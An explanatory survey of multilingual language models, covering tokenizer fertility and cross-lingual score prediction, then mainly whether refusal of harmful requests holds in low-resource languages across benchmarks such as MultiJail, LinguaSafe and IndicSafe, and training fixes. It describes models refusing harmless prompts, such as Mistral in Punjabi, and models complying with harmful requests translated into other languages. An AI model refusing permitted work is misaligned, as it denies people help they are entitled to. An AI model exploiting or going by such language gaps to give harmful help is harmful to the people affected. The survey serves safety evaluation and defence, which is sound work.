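A tokenizer divides text into the pieces, called tokens, that a model reads, using a vocabulary built from the most frequent strings in its training text. It usually keeps common English words whole but splits words from languages that are rarer in that text. The Swahili word "nitakupenda" ("I will love you") consists of the meaningful parts ni-ta-ku-penda, but a tokenizer trained on little Swahili might produce something like "nit-aku-pen-da". The model then has to assemble the meaning from fragments that also occur in unrelated words. The average number of tokens per word is called fertility.

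Splitting words into more tokens seems to make a language harder to model. *TokEval* (2026) compared tokenizers on the same languages and found that, within a language, higher fertility (more tokens per word) went with worse text prediction. Pooling the languages can hide this relation because some, such as Tamil and Bengali, have high error whatever the tokenizer.

Fertility is a much less reliable guide to which languages a model will fail on. *The Token Tax* (2025) used it to predict accuracy across 16 languages, with a separate regression for each combination of model and subject. In elementary maths, fertility explained 52% of the variation for the open-weight model Aya 23 35B but only 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 14 of the 50 regressions, it explained less than 10%.

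Developers usually build tokenizers from the same kind of text as the models, so heavy splitting is partly a result of having little text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tried to separate the effects of splitting and lack of text by controlling for fertility, which measures how heavily a tokenizer splits words. A language's share of web text still predicted two measures of the model's internal activity. Neither measure is task accuracy, so the result only suggests that lack of text does damage beyond its effect on the tokenizer.

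Some very low scores probably have more to do with word boundaries than with understanding. XLM-R scored 77.4% on XNLI in Thai but 1.3 out of 100 in Thai entity recognition. Thai doesn't put spaces between words, so a tagger that learned name boundaries from English may mark the wrong stretch of text even when it recognises the name.

### Predicting the score in an untested language

When a language has no test, researchers can estimate a model's score in it from the model's scores in languages that have one. They describe each language with numbers, fit a formula that predicts the known scores from those numbers, and apply it to the new language.

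Some of the numbers come from typological databases, which record features such as whether the verb precedes the object. Grambank covers 195 grammatical features in several thousand languages, and the lang2vec tool combines several databases of grammar and sounds. Blaschke and colleagues measured similarity as the share of features on which two languages agree, counting only features documented for both. If 150 features are documented for both languages and the languages agree on 105 of them, their similarity is 0.70.

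LangRank, a tool from 2019, learns from past transfer experiments to rank possible source languages for a target. It can recommend only the languages it was trained on, 30 for parsing and 60 for tagging. Simple rules can also work. For parsing, the source with the most similar syntax scored an average of 7 points lower than the best possible source, while the one with the most labelled data scored 21 points lower.

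A prediction for Swahili on XNLI shows how a regression works. Fitting mBERT's accuracy in the other 13 target languages to $x$, the number of Wikipedia articles in millions, gives

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 67.91 + 10.17\,\log_{10} x.$$

Swahili has about 0.05 million articles, so the prediction is $67.91 + 10.17 \times (-1.301) \approx 54.7\%$. The actual score was 49.7%, 5.0 points below the prediction. Predicting the average of the 13 languages, 65.4%, would have given an error of 15.7 points.

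Repeating this for each of the 14 languages gives an average error of 3.2 points, about half the 6.3 points from predicting each language's result as the average of the others. The formula underestimates Bulgarian by 7.4 points and Greek by 7.0. Both are Indo-European, while the largest overestimates are for Swahili, Thai and Arabic, so relatedness to English may explain some of the error. But the formula also overestimates German and Russian, which are also Indo-European, and with only 14 languages, adding features could easily fit noise. XNLI's translation errors also limit the accuracy of any such prediction.

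### Gaps in current models

Resource level has no standard definition. *BYOL* (2026) calls a language low-resource if a large cleaned collection of web text contains between 5 million and 2 billion words of it, and high-resource if it contains over 100 billion. Other studies use a 2020 classification with classes from 0 to 5, so their "low-resource" groups may contain different languages.

Recent models still do much worse in languages with little text. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) used a test on which guessing scores 50%. The pretrained Gemma 4 31B scored 98.9% in the languages with the most text, but every model family scored between 60% and 69% in the group with the least text. Later training to follow instructions lowered scores in every group, and lowered them more in the groups with less text.

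*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through a series of languages and back. A judge gave Gemini 3 Flash average scores of 93.0 for high-resource languages, 91.6 for medium-resource ones and 79.4 for low-resource ones. The choice of model matters most for low-resource languages, where the next-best model scored 64.4 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 27.8.

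The gap between high- and low-resource languages seems to be narrowing. In *M-GATE* (2026), average translation scores rose over successive model releases from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource ones. High-resource scores had little room to rise, but the best recent models reach about 0.74 in low-resource languages, which is a large improvement.

In reading comprehension, resource level explains less of the loss. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same professionally translated articles in 18 languages and had them answer in English. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with an English reference answer. The average score was 0.456 after reading English and 0.077 lower across 16 target languages. Languages in higher resource classes lost less (a rank correlation of −0.594),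 but the effects of script and fertility were inconclusive.

However, the models already lost 0.061 in Portuguese, which has plenty of text, and they lost less than that in Swahili. The average loss across the 16 languages was only 0.016 larger than the loss in Portuguese. Part of the loss common to all of them may come from the scoring, because a model that reads an English passage can reuse its wording and match the English reference more closely. The extra 0.016 is therefore a better estimate of the loss due to lower resources in this test.

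### What an average can hide

Suppose that two models score 90% in English and are tested in ten other languages. Model A scores 84% in every one. Model B scores 88% in nine and 48% in the tenth. Model B's transfer gap is

$$\frac{9 \times 2 + 42}{10} = 6 \text{ points},$$

the same as model A's. In a test with 28 target languages, such as MMLU-ProX-Lite, a 42-point loss in one language would add only 1.5 points to the gap.

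The language with the large loss is likely to be one with little text, and its speakers would get a model that is wrong more than half the time. Averages by resource level help, but a group's average can still hide an outlier, as the Swahili result in the comprehension test shows. Evaluators should publish the score for every language and name the lowest-scoring language beside the average.

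## Whether safety behaviour holds outside English

A model's least accurate language is not always its least safe. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 commercial models in ten languages and found that six gave unsafe answers most often in English. OpenAI's models followed the more familiar pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

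### What a refusal depends on

To refuse a harmful request for the right reason, a model has to understand the request, recognise that answering would cause harm, and decline. Good capability transfer ensures only that the model understands the request in another language. Recognising harm and declining depend largely on safety training, and if the model learned to refuse from English examples, its refusals may depend partly on English wording. It could then answer a harmful request in Swahili even if it can translate the request perfectly.

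The harm also depends on whether the answer is any use. If a model refuses a share $r$ of harmful requests, and a share $u$ of its other replies would really help someone do harm, then the rate of harmful help is $(1-r)u$. Some invented figures show how this can vary:

| Language | Refused | Useful when not refused | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Swahili | 90% | 80% | 8.0% |
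| A language with very little text | 40% | 2% | 1.2% |

The model refuses least in the last language but also does the least harm there, because it can hardly write the language. If the developer improves the model until half of its replies in that language are useful, without changing how often it refuses, the rate of harmful help rises from 1.2% to 30%. A gap in refusals that was harmless in an old model can therefore become dangerous as models get better at low-resource languages.

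### How the benchmarks differ

Researchers have mostly tested safety in other languages by translating harmful English requests, the same method used for XNLI's inference items. XSafety and MultiJail, two of the four benchmarks below, are early examples of this work. For *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) added text from speakers of each language, and for *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote requests about South Asian society.

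| Benchmark | Items | Languages | Origin of the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | About 28,000 | 10 | Machine translation from English |
| MultiJail | 3,150 | 10 | Translation of 315 English requests |
| LinguaSafe | 45,000 | 12 | Translated, locally adapted and original text |
| IndicSafe | 6,000 | 12 | Translation by native speakers of 500 English prompts |

Ning and colleagues describe MultiJail as machine-translated, while Zhang and colleagues say its makers claimed that native speakers translated it. Native speakers who checked 945 of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali items for Zhang and colleagues found translation errors in 11%.

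Translation errors matter because they can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and the model's answer may then look like a safety failure. In samples of 500 items, Ning and colleagues found errors in 71% of a language model's first translations into Bengali and 36% of those into Malay. After automatic revision and human correction, the rates fell to 12% and 3%.

### Early results on XSafety

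The first multilingual safety tests, in 2023 and 2024, found that models were much less safe outside English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reprints XSafety's harmlessness scores for four models of that period and adds each model's lowest score. Higher scores mean safer responses. The non-English averages below are calculated from the paper's table.

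| Model | English | Average of the other languages | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 84.1 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 81.3 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama 2 | 85.4 | 76.4 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 66.6 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

ChatGPT had the best average score, but its lowest score in any language was worse than PaLM-2's, so which model was safer depended on whether a developer cared more about the average user or the worst-served one. Llama 2's lowest score is not fully comparable because it had no scores in Arabic or Bengali. All four models are obsolete, and their scores don't show how safe current models are.

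### Recognising harm and declining in LinguaSafe

LinguaSafe tests recognition and refusal separately. In its direct test, the model answers multiple-choice questions about which content is harmful. In its indirect test, the model replies to requests, and automatic classifiers judge whether it refused and whether the reply was safe. The published vulnerability score combines the two, and lower is better. These are some of the results:

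| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Thai | Hungarian | Bengali | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 27.6 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 19.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 23.5 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.6 | 26.9 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 31.6 | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 26.7 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Ning and colleagues conclude that most models are significantly safer in English. Eight of the nine models scored better in English than on average in the other 11 languages, but English was the best language for only four. The amount of text in a language was also a poor predictor of safety. GPT-4o, for example, did worse in Chinese than in Malay, which has far less text.

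Some good scores may come from refusing too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it also refused more harmless requests that looked risky. Ning and colleagues suggest that its safety training had too few borderline examples in those languages. Claude's scores also need some caution because the paper gives its average as 12.0, but its 12 language scores average 15.5.

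As with other tests that include original texts, a worse score in Hungarian may only mean that the Hungarian items were harder.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An unsafe answer in Swahili can come from a model that is weak in every language, a request that is hard to refuse in any language, a general problem with Swahili, or a problem specific to that request in Swahili. An ordinary failure rate combines all of these causes. Zhang and colleagues, at Stanford University, separated them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions together.

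The study tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on MultiJail's 315 requests in ten languages. Most were the developers' smaller, cheaper models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer ones have since appeared. Each model ran under up to four randomness settings, making 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered each of the 3,150 prompts ten times, giving $61 \times 3{,}150 \times 10 \approx 1.9$ million responses.

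GPT-5.2 graded the responses from 5 for a clear refusal to 1 for full compliance, and gave 0 to incoherent or missing ones. Zhang and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as safe and dropped the zeros, which made up only 0.7% of the total. They then modelled the probability that configuration $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,(a_{jL}-d_{iL})\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

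The configuration's robustness in that language is $a_{jL}=\theta_j+\delta_{jL}$, and the prompt's difficulty in it is $d_{iL}=\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL}$.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | The configuration's general robustness |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much its robustness changes in language $L$ |
| $\beta_i$ | How hard the prompt is to refuse in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | The extra difficulty of language $L$ for all prompts |
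| $\tau_{iL}$ | The extra difficulty of this prompt in language $L$ |
| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones |

For English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero. Suppose $\alpha=1$, $\theta=2$ and $\beta=0.5$. The chance of a safe response in English is then $\sigma(1.5)\approx 82\%$. If the model is slightly less robust in Swahili ($\delta=-0.3$) and Swahili is slightly harder for every prompt ($\gamma=0.2$), the chance falls to $\sigma(1.0)\approx 73\%$. If this particular prompt is also much harder in Swahili ($\tau=1.5$), it falls to $\sigma(-0.5)\approx 38\%$.

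The data alone cannot separate the general language effect $\gamma$ from the prompt-specific gaps $\tau$, because raising $\gamma$ by one and lowering every $\tau$ in that language by one gives the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty changed least between languages and kept their $\tau$ values close to zero. They also assumed that most other prompts have little or no language-specific gap. In simulations, this selection method worked well unless a large share of prompts became harder. The estimated split between $\gamma$ and $\tau$ depends partly on these choices.

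### Which factor mattered most

To see which factors help predict safety, Zhang and colleagues hid 20% of the data and tried to predict it. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What the predictor uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| The average for the language | 0.531 |
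| All the terms except $\tau$ | 0.888 |
| The average for that prompt in that language | 0.896 |
| All the terms | 0.940 |

The prompt seems to matter most. Predicting failures from the language alone is barely better than guessing, but adding the identity of the prompt raises the AUC to 0.896, even without knowing which model answered. Many models therefore fail on much the same prompts. For a developer whose models were absent from the training data, this simple average beat the full method, by 0.863 to 0.834. These figures compare predictors and do not show exactly what share of the failures each factor causes.

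Including the prompt-specific gap $\tau$ improved the AUC by about 0.05. Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in $\tau$, so most of it comes from differences between individual prompts. Estimates from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.904, which suggests the variation isn't mainly noise. But the choice of English as the reference affects which prompts have the largest gaps. With other reference languages, the lists of the top 100 shared only about 55 prompts on average.

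The gaps were most common in the two languages with the least text. Of the prompts outside the group of 40, 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder to refuse than the general language effect predicted, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Large gaps were more common for theft and weapons than for discrimination. Models also responded less consistently in low-resource languages, so a single attempt per request is a poor measure there.

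Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, although severe mistranslations accounted for some of the largest gaps. Native speakers also reviewed 30 perfectly translated items with very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI, in 12 of them. This suggests that such mismatches cause some of the gaps, but the sample is too small to show how common they are.

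### Models that were least safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from xAI's Grok family and all four from DeepSeek. It was also the least safe for six of the 16 models, which is a more informative count because configurations of the same model are not independent. If the least safe language were random, we would expect it to be English for one or two models.

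Across all the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the Bengali rate was lower because Grok understood the language too poorly to comply. Using another language model, they found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, and removing these changed the unsafe rates by less than a percentage point. They also examined 300 pairs of responses by hand and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals of the same requests in low-resource languages.

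Zhang and colleagues don't know the cause. One possibility is that MultiJail's requests work best in English because they were written in English. The researchers consider this unlikely, partly because 22 of 53 configurations were also least safe in English on XSafety, whose makers translated it differently. But most of XSafety's requests also come from English, so this result doesn't rule out that explanation. A better test would use harmful requests written by Bengali speakers and translated into English.

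Several model families stayed fairly safe across the ten languages. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 2.3% to 4.4% for Claude, 2.9% to 3.0% for DeepSeek and 4.2% to 6.6% for GPT, depending on the configuration. Gemini ranged from 3.5% to 11.8% and Grok from 5.3% to 28.1%. For many models, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of language.

### Twelve South Asian languages

IndicSafe covers subjects that most safety tests leave out, such as caste, religious conflict and Indian politics. Its 500 prompts include 125 harmless ones, 45 that are deliberately ambiguous and only 51 requests for harmful instructions. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave the prompts to ten models in 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

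They report that a model's responses to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time, and conclude that models' safety judgements differ in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. That figure greatly overstates the effect of changing from one language to another, because one different label among the 12 counts as a failure. If each response independently had an 84.3% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree only $0.843^{12}\approx 12.8\%$ of the time.

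The labels add further disagreement. A safe answer in Hindi and a refusal in Odia count as different, although neither does harm. The instructions also let human annotators label an appropriate refusal "safe", so two identical refusals could get different labels. The grader's errors also accumulate over 12 languages. If GPT-4o mislabelled 5% of responses at random, a perfectly consistent model would get 12 correct labels only 54% of the time.

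The results for individual models are more informative. Consistency is the paper's measure of how stable a model's labels are across languages.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 | 78.7% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% | 74.5% |
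| Mistral 7B | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% | 58.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% | 63.8% |

Grok-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 rarely gave unsafe responses in these languages. The newer Grok models gave them much more often on MultiJail, but IndicSafe has many harmless prompts and few requests for harmful instructions. GPT-4o mini gave more unsafe responses on IndicSafe (20.7%) than on MultiJail (at most 6.6%). A model's safety ranking therefore depends heavily on the kind of request.

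A model can also be consistent across languages without being safe. Qwen's share of safe responses varied less between languages than any other model's, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, because its responses were almost never safe in any of them. Mistral refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, which would make it frustrating to use even where it did no harm.

### Incoherent answers and weak graders

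Suppose that a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in a low-resource language. In English, it refuses 85 and gives a harmful answer to 15. In the other language, it refuses 55, gives a harmful answer to 15 and produces 30 incoherent replies. Two scoring rules then give very different results:

| Rule | English | Low-resource language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except a refusal is unsafe | 15% | 45% | 30 points |
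| Only answers that would help someone do harm are unsafe | 15% | 15% | 0 |

The stricter rule measures how often the model fails to refuse, while the other measures how often it helps. Leaving out the incoherent replies, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives $15/70\approx 21\%$ and a difference of 6 points. Leaving them out had little effect in their study because few replies were incoherent. It could matter a great deal for Qwen in Odia, where GPT-4o labelled 53.8% of responses as ambiguous, a category that includes nonsensical answers.

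Even with a clear rule, a grader may read some languages badly. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 3% of requests in both English and Swahili, and that the grader catches 90% of them in both languages. If it also wrongly flags 1% of safe responses in English and 5% in Swahili, the measured rates are

$$0.03\times0.9+0.97\times0.01\approx3.7\%, \qquad 0.03\times0.9+0.97\times0.05\approx7.6\%.$$

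The model then appears twice as unsafe in Swahili, although its behaviour is the same. False alarms have such a large effect because most responses are safe.

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's grades with those of two people on 30 responses per language. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.96 in English but about 0.73 in Chinese and Bengali and 0.74 in Javanese. Agreement was perfect in Swahili, but the two people read Google's translations of those responses, so they and the grader could have missed the same problems. IndicSafe's human check gave a kappa of about 0.64 for its four labels.

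Changing the grader can also affect the results as much as changing the language. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the grader, GPT-4o mini's unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, and one Grok configuration's rose from 28.8% to 32.7%. A difference of three or four points between languages is therefore weak evidence unless speakers of both languages have checked the grades. Results are easier to interpret when evaluators publish separate figures for refusals, harmful answers and incoherent replies in each language, along with refusals of harmless requests.

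### What developers report

Outsiders could interpret these results better if they knew which languages a developer had used in safety training and testing. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, whose developers had published reports about them. As of May 2025, twenty supported many languages, but the reports for only five described multilingual safety training and attempts to find failures. The count covers only what developers reported, and they may have done more.

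Academic research also focuses mostly on English. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics between 2020 and 2024. Among those about language model safety, English-only papers outnumbered the rest by five in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so readers could easily assume that the results hold in every language.

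## How safety training transfers inside a model, and training that helps

With open-weight models, unlike with commercial ones, researchers can choose the language of the safety training. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used 2,889 English examples to retrain refusal in two Llama 3.1 models that had largely lost it. In the smaller model, the rate of harmful answers across 12 European languages fell from 59.4% to 2.5%. After the training, the larger model gave almost no harmful answers in English, but it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian.

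### Two hypotheses

Safety training might link a model's behavior to concepts that it represents the same way in every language. A request for help with fraud would then produce much the same internal representation in English and Latvian, and training would link that representation to refusing. Training might instead link the behavior partly to English wording, such as phrases common in harmful English requests.

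An invented example shows why English data can't settle the question. Suppose that a model refuses when a score $s$ is above 1, with

$$s = a\,h + b\,w,$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful request and $w$ is 1 if the request contains typical harmful English wording. A model with $a=2$ and $b=0$ and a model with $a=0.8$ and $b=1.2$ both score 2 on a harmful English request. In Latvian, $w$ is 0, so the first still scores 2 and refuses, while the second scores 0.8 and answers. English safety examples leave the balance between $a$ and $b$ open, much as English task labels leave a classifier's accuracy in Thai open.

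The hypotheses make different predictions for a language without safety examples:

| Language | If training attaches to concepts | If it attaches partly to English wording |
|---|---|---|
| One the model reads well | It refuses about as often as in English | It understands the request but refuses less often |
| One the model reads badly | It refuses less often | It refuses less often |
| One closely related to English | No advantage over other languages it reads equally well | It refuses more often than in unrelated languages |

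Failures in a language that the model reads badly fit both hypotheses, so they are weak evidence for either.

### Evidence that refusals carry over

Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that English preference training against toxic text lowered toxicity in many other languages. This shows that English examples can change what a model writes in other languages, although avoiding toxic wording is a different behaviour from refusing a request.

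Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*) cite Dang and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2025) as evidence that English preference training and reward models, which score a model's answers during training, can improve refusals in other languages. They object that this work relied heavily on literal translations and on moderate- or high-resource languages. Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026, *Safety Kernel*) and others have found that some models rely partly on the same internal components to refuse in different languages.

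Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, fine-tuned two models on the same set of about 2,000 English safety examples and tested them on MultiJail's requests in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The training transferred to these languages in Llama 3.1 8B, whose average rate of unsafe answers fell from 46.0% to 24.2%. It did not transfer on average in Qwen3 8B, whose rate went from 41.4% to 41.3%, although its rate in English fell from 21.9% to 1.9%.

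These experiments probably overstate how well training on English examples alone transfers to other languages, because the models had already received safety training, possibly in several languages. The English examples may have strengthened or revived refusals the models had learned earlier. A cleaner test would start from a model with no safety training.

### Harmful requests in four African languages

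Oppong and colleagues looked for English safety representations in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They machine-translated harmful English requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. The same speakers then wrote localised versions, which kept the harmful intent but used phrasing natural in their communities.

In each language, the researchers averaged a model's internal vectors for the harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. Let $r_{\text{en}}$ be this difference in English and $r_\ell$ the difference in language $\ell$. The share of the English difference that reappears in the other language is

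$$R = \frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}\times 100\%.$$

$R$ is 100% if the two differences are identical and zero if they are at right angles. These are the results for the literal translations, from a middle layer of each model:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
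| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept a substantial share. The localised prompts gave values within about three points of these, so unfamiliar cultural phrasing can't be the main reason the values are low.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the transfer of safety is severely limited, but a low $R$ can also mean that the model separates harmful from harmless prompts in a different direction in the second language, which might also lead to refusal. For example, if $r_{\text{en}}=(2,0)$ and $r_\ell=(0.2,3)$, then $R$ is only 10%, yet the model separates the two kinds of prompts more widely in the second language than in English.

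The measured separation was smaller in the African languages than in English. $R$ equals the relative length of the two differences multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so the published cosines imply that the African-language differences were 28% to 60% as long as the English ones. The models may have understood the African-language prompts less well, which is consistent with both hypotheses.

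The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vector, to tell harmful English prompts from harmless ones. The probe was accurate in English but often missed harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi. In Mistral, it classified harmful Swahili prompts as harmful with fairly high confidence, even though $R$ was negative there.

To connect these measures with behaviour, Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce one of several standard refusal phrases. The average probability was about 1%, and they infer from this that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. This inference is too strong, because a model can refuse in many other words. Hausa had by far the highest probability, 3.6% compared with about 0.2% in the other languages, but its values of $R$ were close to zero, so $R$ was a poor guide even to this rough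 measure of refusal.

In one reply, Mistral complied with a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. This is a better sign of separation because the model had clearly understood the request, but a single reply can't show how often this happens.

Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational. Low values of $R$ and rare refusals could both result from too little training text, or from a tokenizer that breaks Amharic words into fragments. To show that the missing representation causes the missing refusals, researchers would have to change the representation and check that refusals change while comprehension stays the same.

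### Where safety and language overlap

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, examined whether models represent safety separately from the language of a prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered questions in eight languages about risky uses of technology, and other language models judged whether each answer was harmful. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which express each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features from a large learned list.

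For every layer and language, they selected the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language. They ranked features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

They compared sets of features in two ways. The first, Jaccard overlap, is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so two sets of five that share one feature have an overlap of $1/9\approx0.11$. The second is the average cosine similarity between each feature's direction in one set and the most similar direction in the other. It can detect a relation between two sets that share no features.

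In the late layers, where features predicted safety best, the average similarity between harm features and language features was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.08 to 0.13 in Gemma. Safety and language therefore overlap much more in some models than in others. Some of this difference may come from the method, because the researchers trained their own autoencoders for Llama and Qwen but used ready-made ones for Gemma.

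Languages shared some safety features, especially in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma. In Qwen's late layers, the harm features for Arabic and Russian had a similarity of 0.68. English had the least in common with other languages in the late layers of all three models, which fits poorly with the view that English training creates one shared mechanism.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also infer that refusal is harder to transfer across languages than recognizing harm. Their evidence is mixed, because in the middle layers, features that predicted harmless answers were shared across languages more than features that predicted harmful answers.

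To test whether features that predict harmful answers also cause them, the researchers altered some of these features and observed the replies. The safety of the replies changed, and sometimes their language did too, mostly where the safety and language features overlapped more. This is causal evidence that safety and language are connected in these models, but it comes from a handful of experiments and doesn't show that English safety training created the connection. Each hypothesis seems partly right, to a degree that depends on the model.

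### Refusal training in 12 languages

The most direct remedy is to add safety examples in more languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues built their training data as follows.

1. Language models wrote harmful requests in each of 12 languages, covering 14 kinds of harm.
2. Two automatic classifiers checked the requests, and the researchers kept those that both judged harmful.
3. For each request, one model wrote a refusal and another wrote a harmful answer.
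4. The classifiers checked the answers, leaving over 4,000 pairs per language for training and testing.

They trained with direct preference optimisation, which makes the refusal $y^+$ more likely and the harmful answer $y^-$ less likely. For a request $x$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

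where $p_0$ is the model before training, $p_\theta$ is the model during training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The percentages below are rates of harmful answers. The last column averages Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Examples | 8B model, all languages | 70B model, all languages | 70B model, six lower-resource languages |
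|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, refusals removed | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training does not ensure safety in other languages, and the 70B results support this. Their claim that training on all 12 languages was safest for both models does not hold for the 8B model, where English-only training did better. Training on all 12 languages used 12 times as many examples as English-only training, so part of its advantage in the 70B model may come from the extra data.

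The small model did well with English training alone, but the share of its answers in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The scoring counts an English refusal of a Czech request as safe, so the model may have been safer partly because it switched to English. The 70B model nearly always kept to the user's language, which might explain why English training protected it less well in Slovenian.

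The researchers also trained separate 8B models on single languages. They report that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese. Relatedness may help, but it mattered less than choosing a source language that the model already handled well. Training on Polish reduced the Czech rate to 5.6%, but training on English reduced it to 2.4% and training on French to 1.9%. The Portuguese rate was also lower after training on English (0.4%) or French (0.8%) than after training on Spanish (1.9%). Training on Latvian left the English rate at 35.0%.

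Average scores on Global-MMLU, which tests knowledge, changed by about 0.3 points or less under every training mix. But when a language model graded replies to 50 everyday prompts per language, its correctness scores usually fell, especially in the lower-resource languages.

### Using a model's English behaviour to teach it

Writing good refusals in Javanese or Swahili is expensive. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid having to write them by using two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student.

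1. The student receives a harmful request in the target language only.
2. The teacher receives the same request with its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in the target language.
3. Either the teacher or the student writes an answer.
4. At every token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher doesn't change.

Some tokens matter more than others. For example, "cannot" may decide whether an answer is a refusal. The method therefore weights each token by the teacher's certainty multiplied by the student's disagreement. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 0.2, the weight is $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.95, the weight is only 0.045. The method then rescales the weights within each answer.

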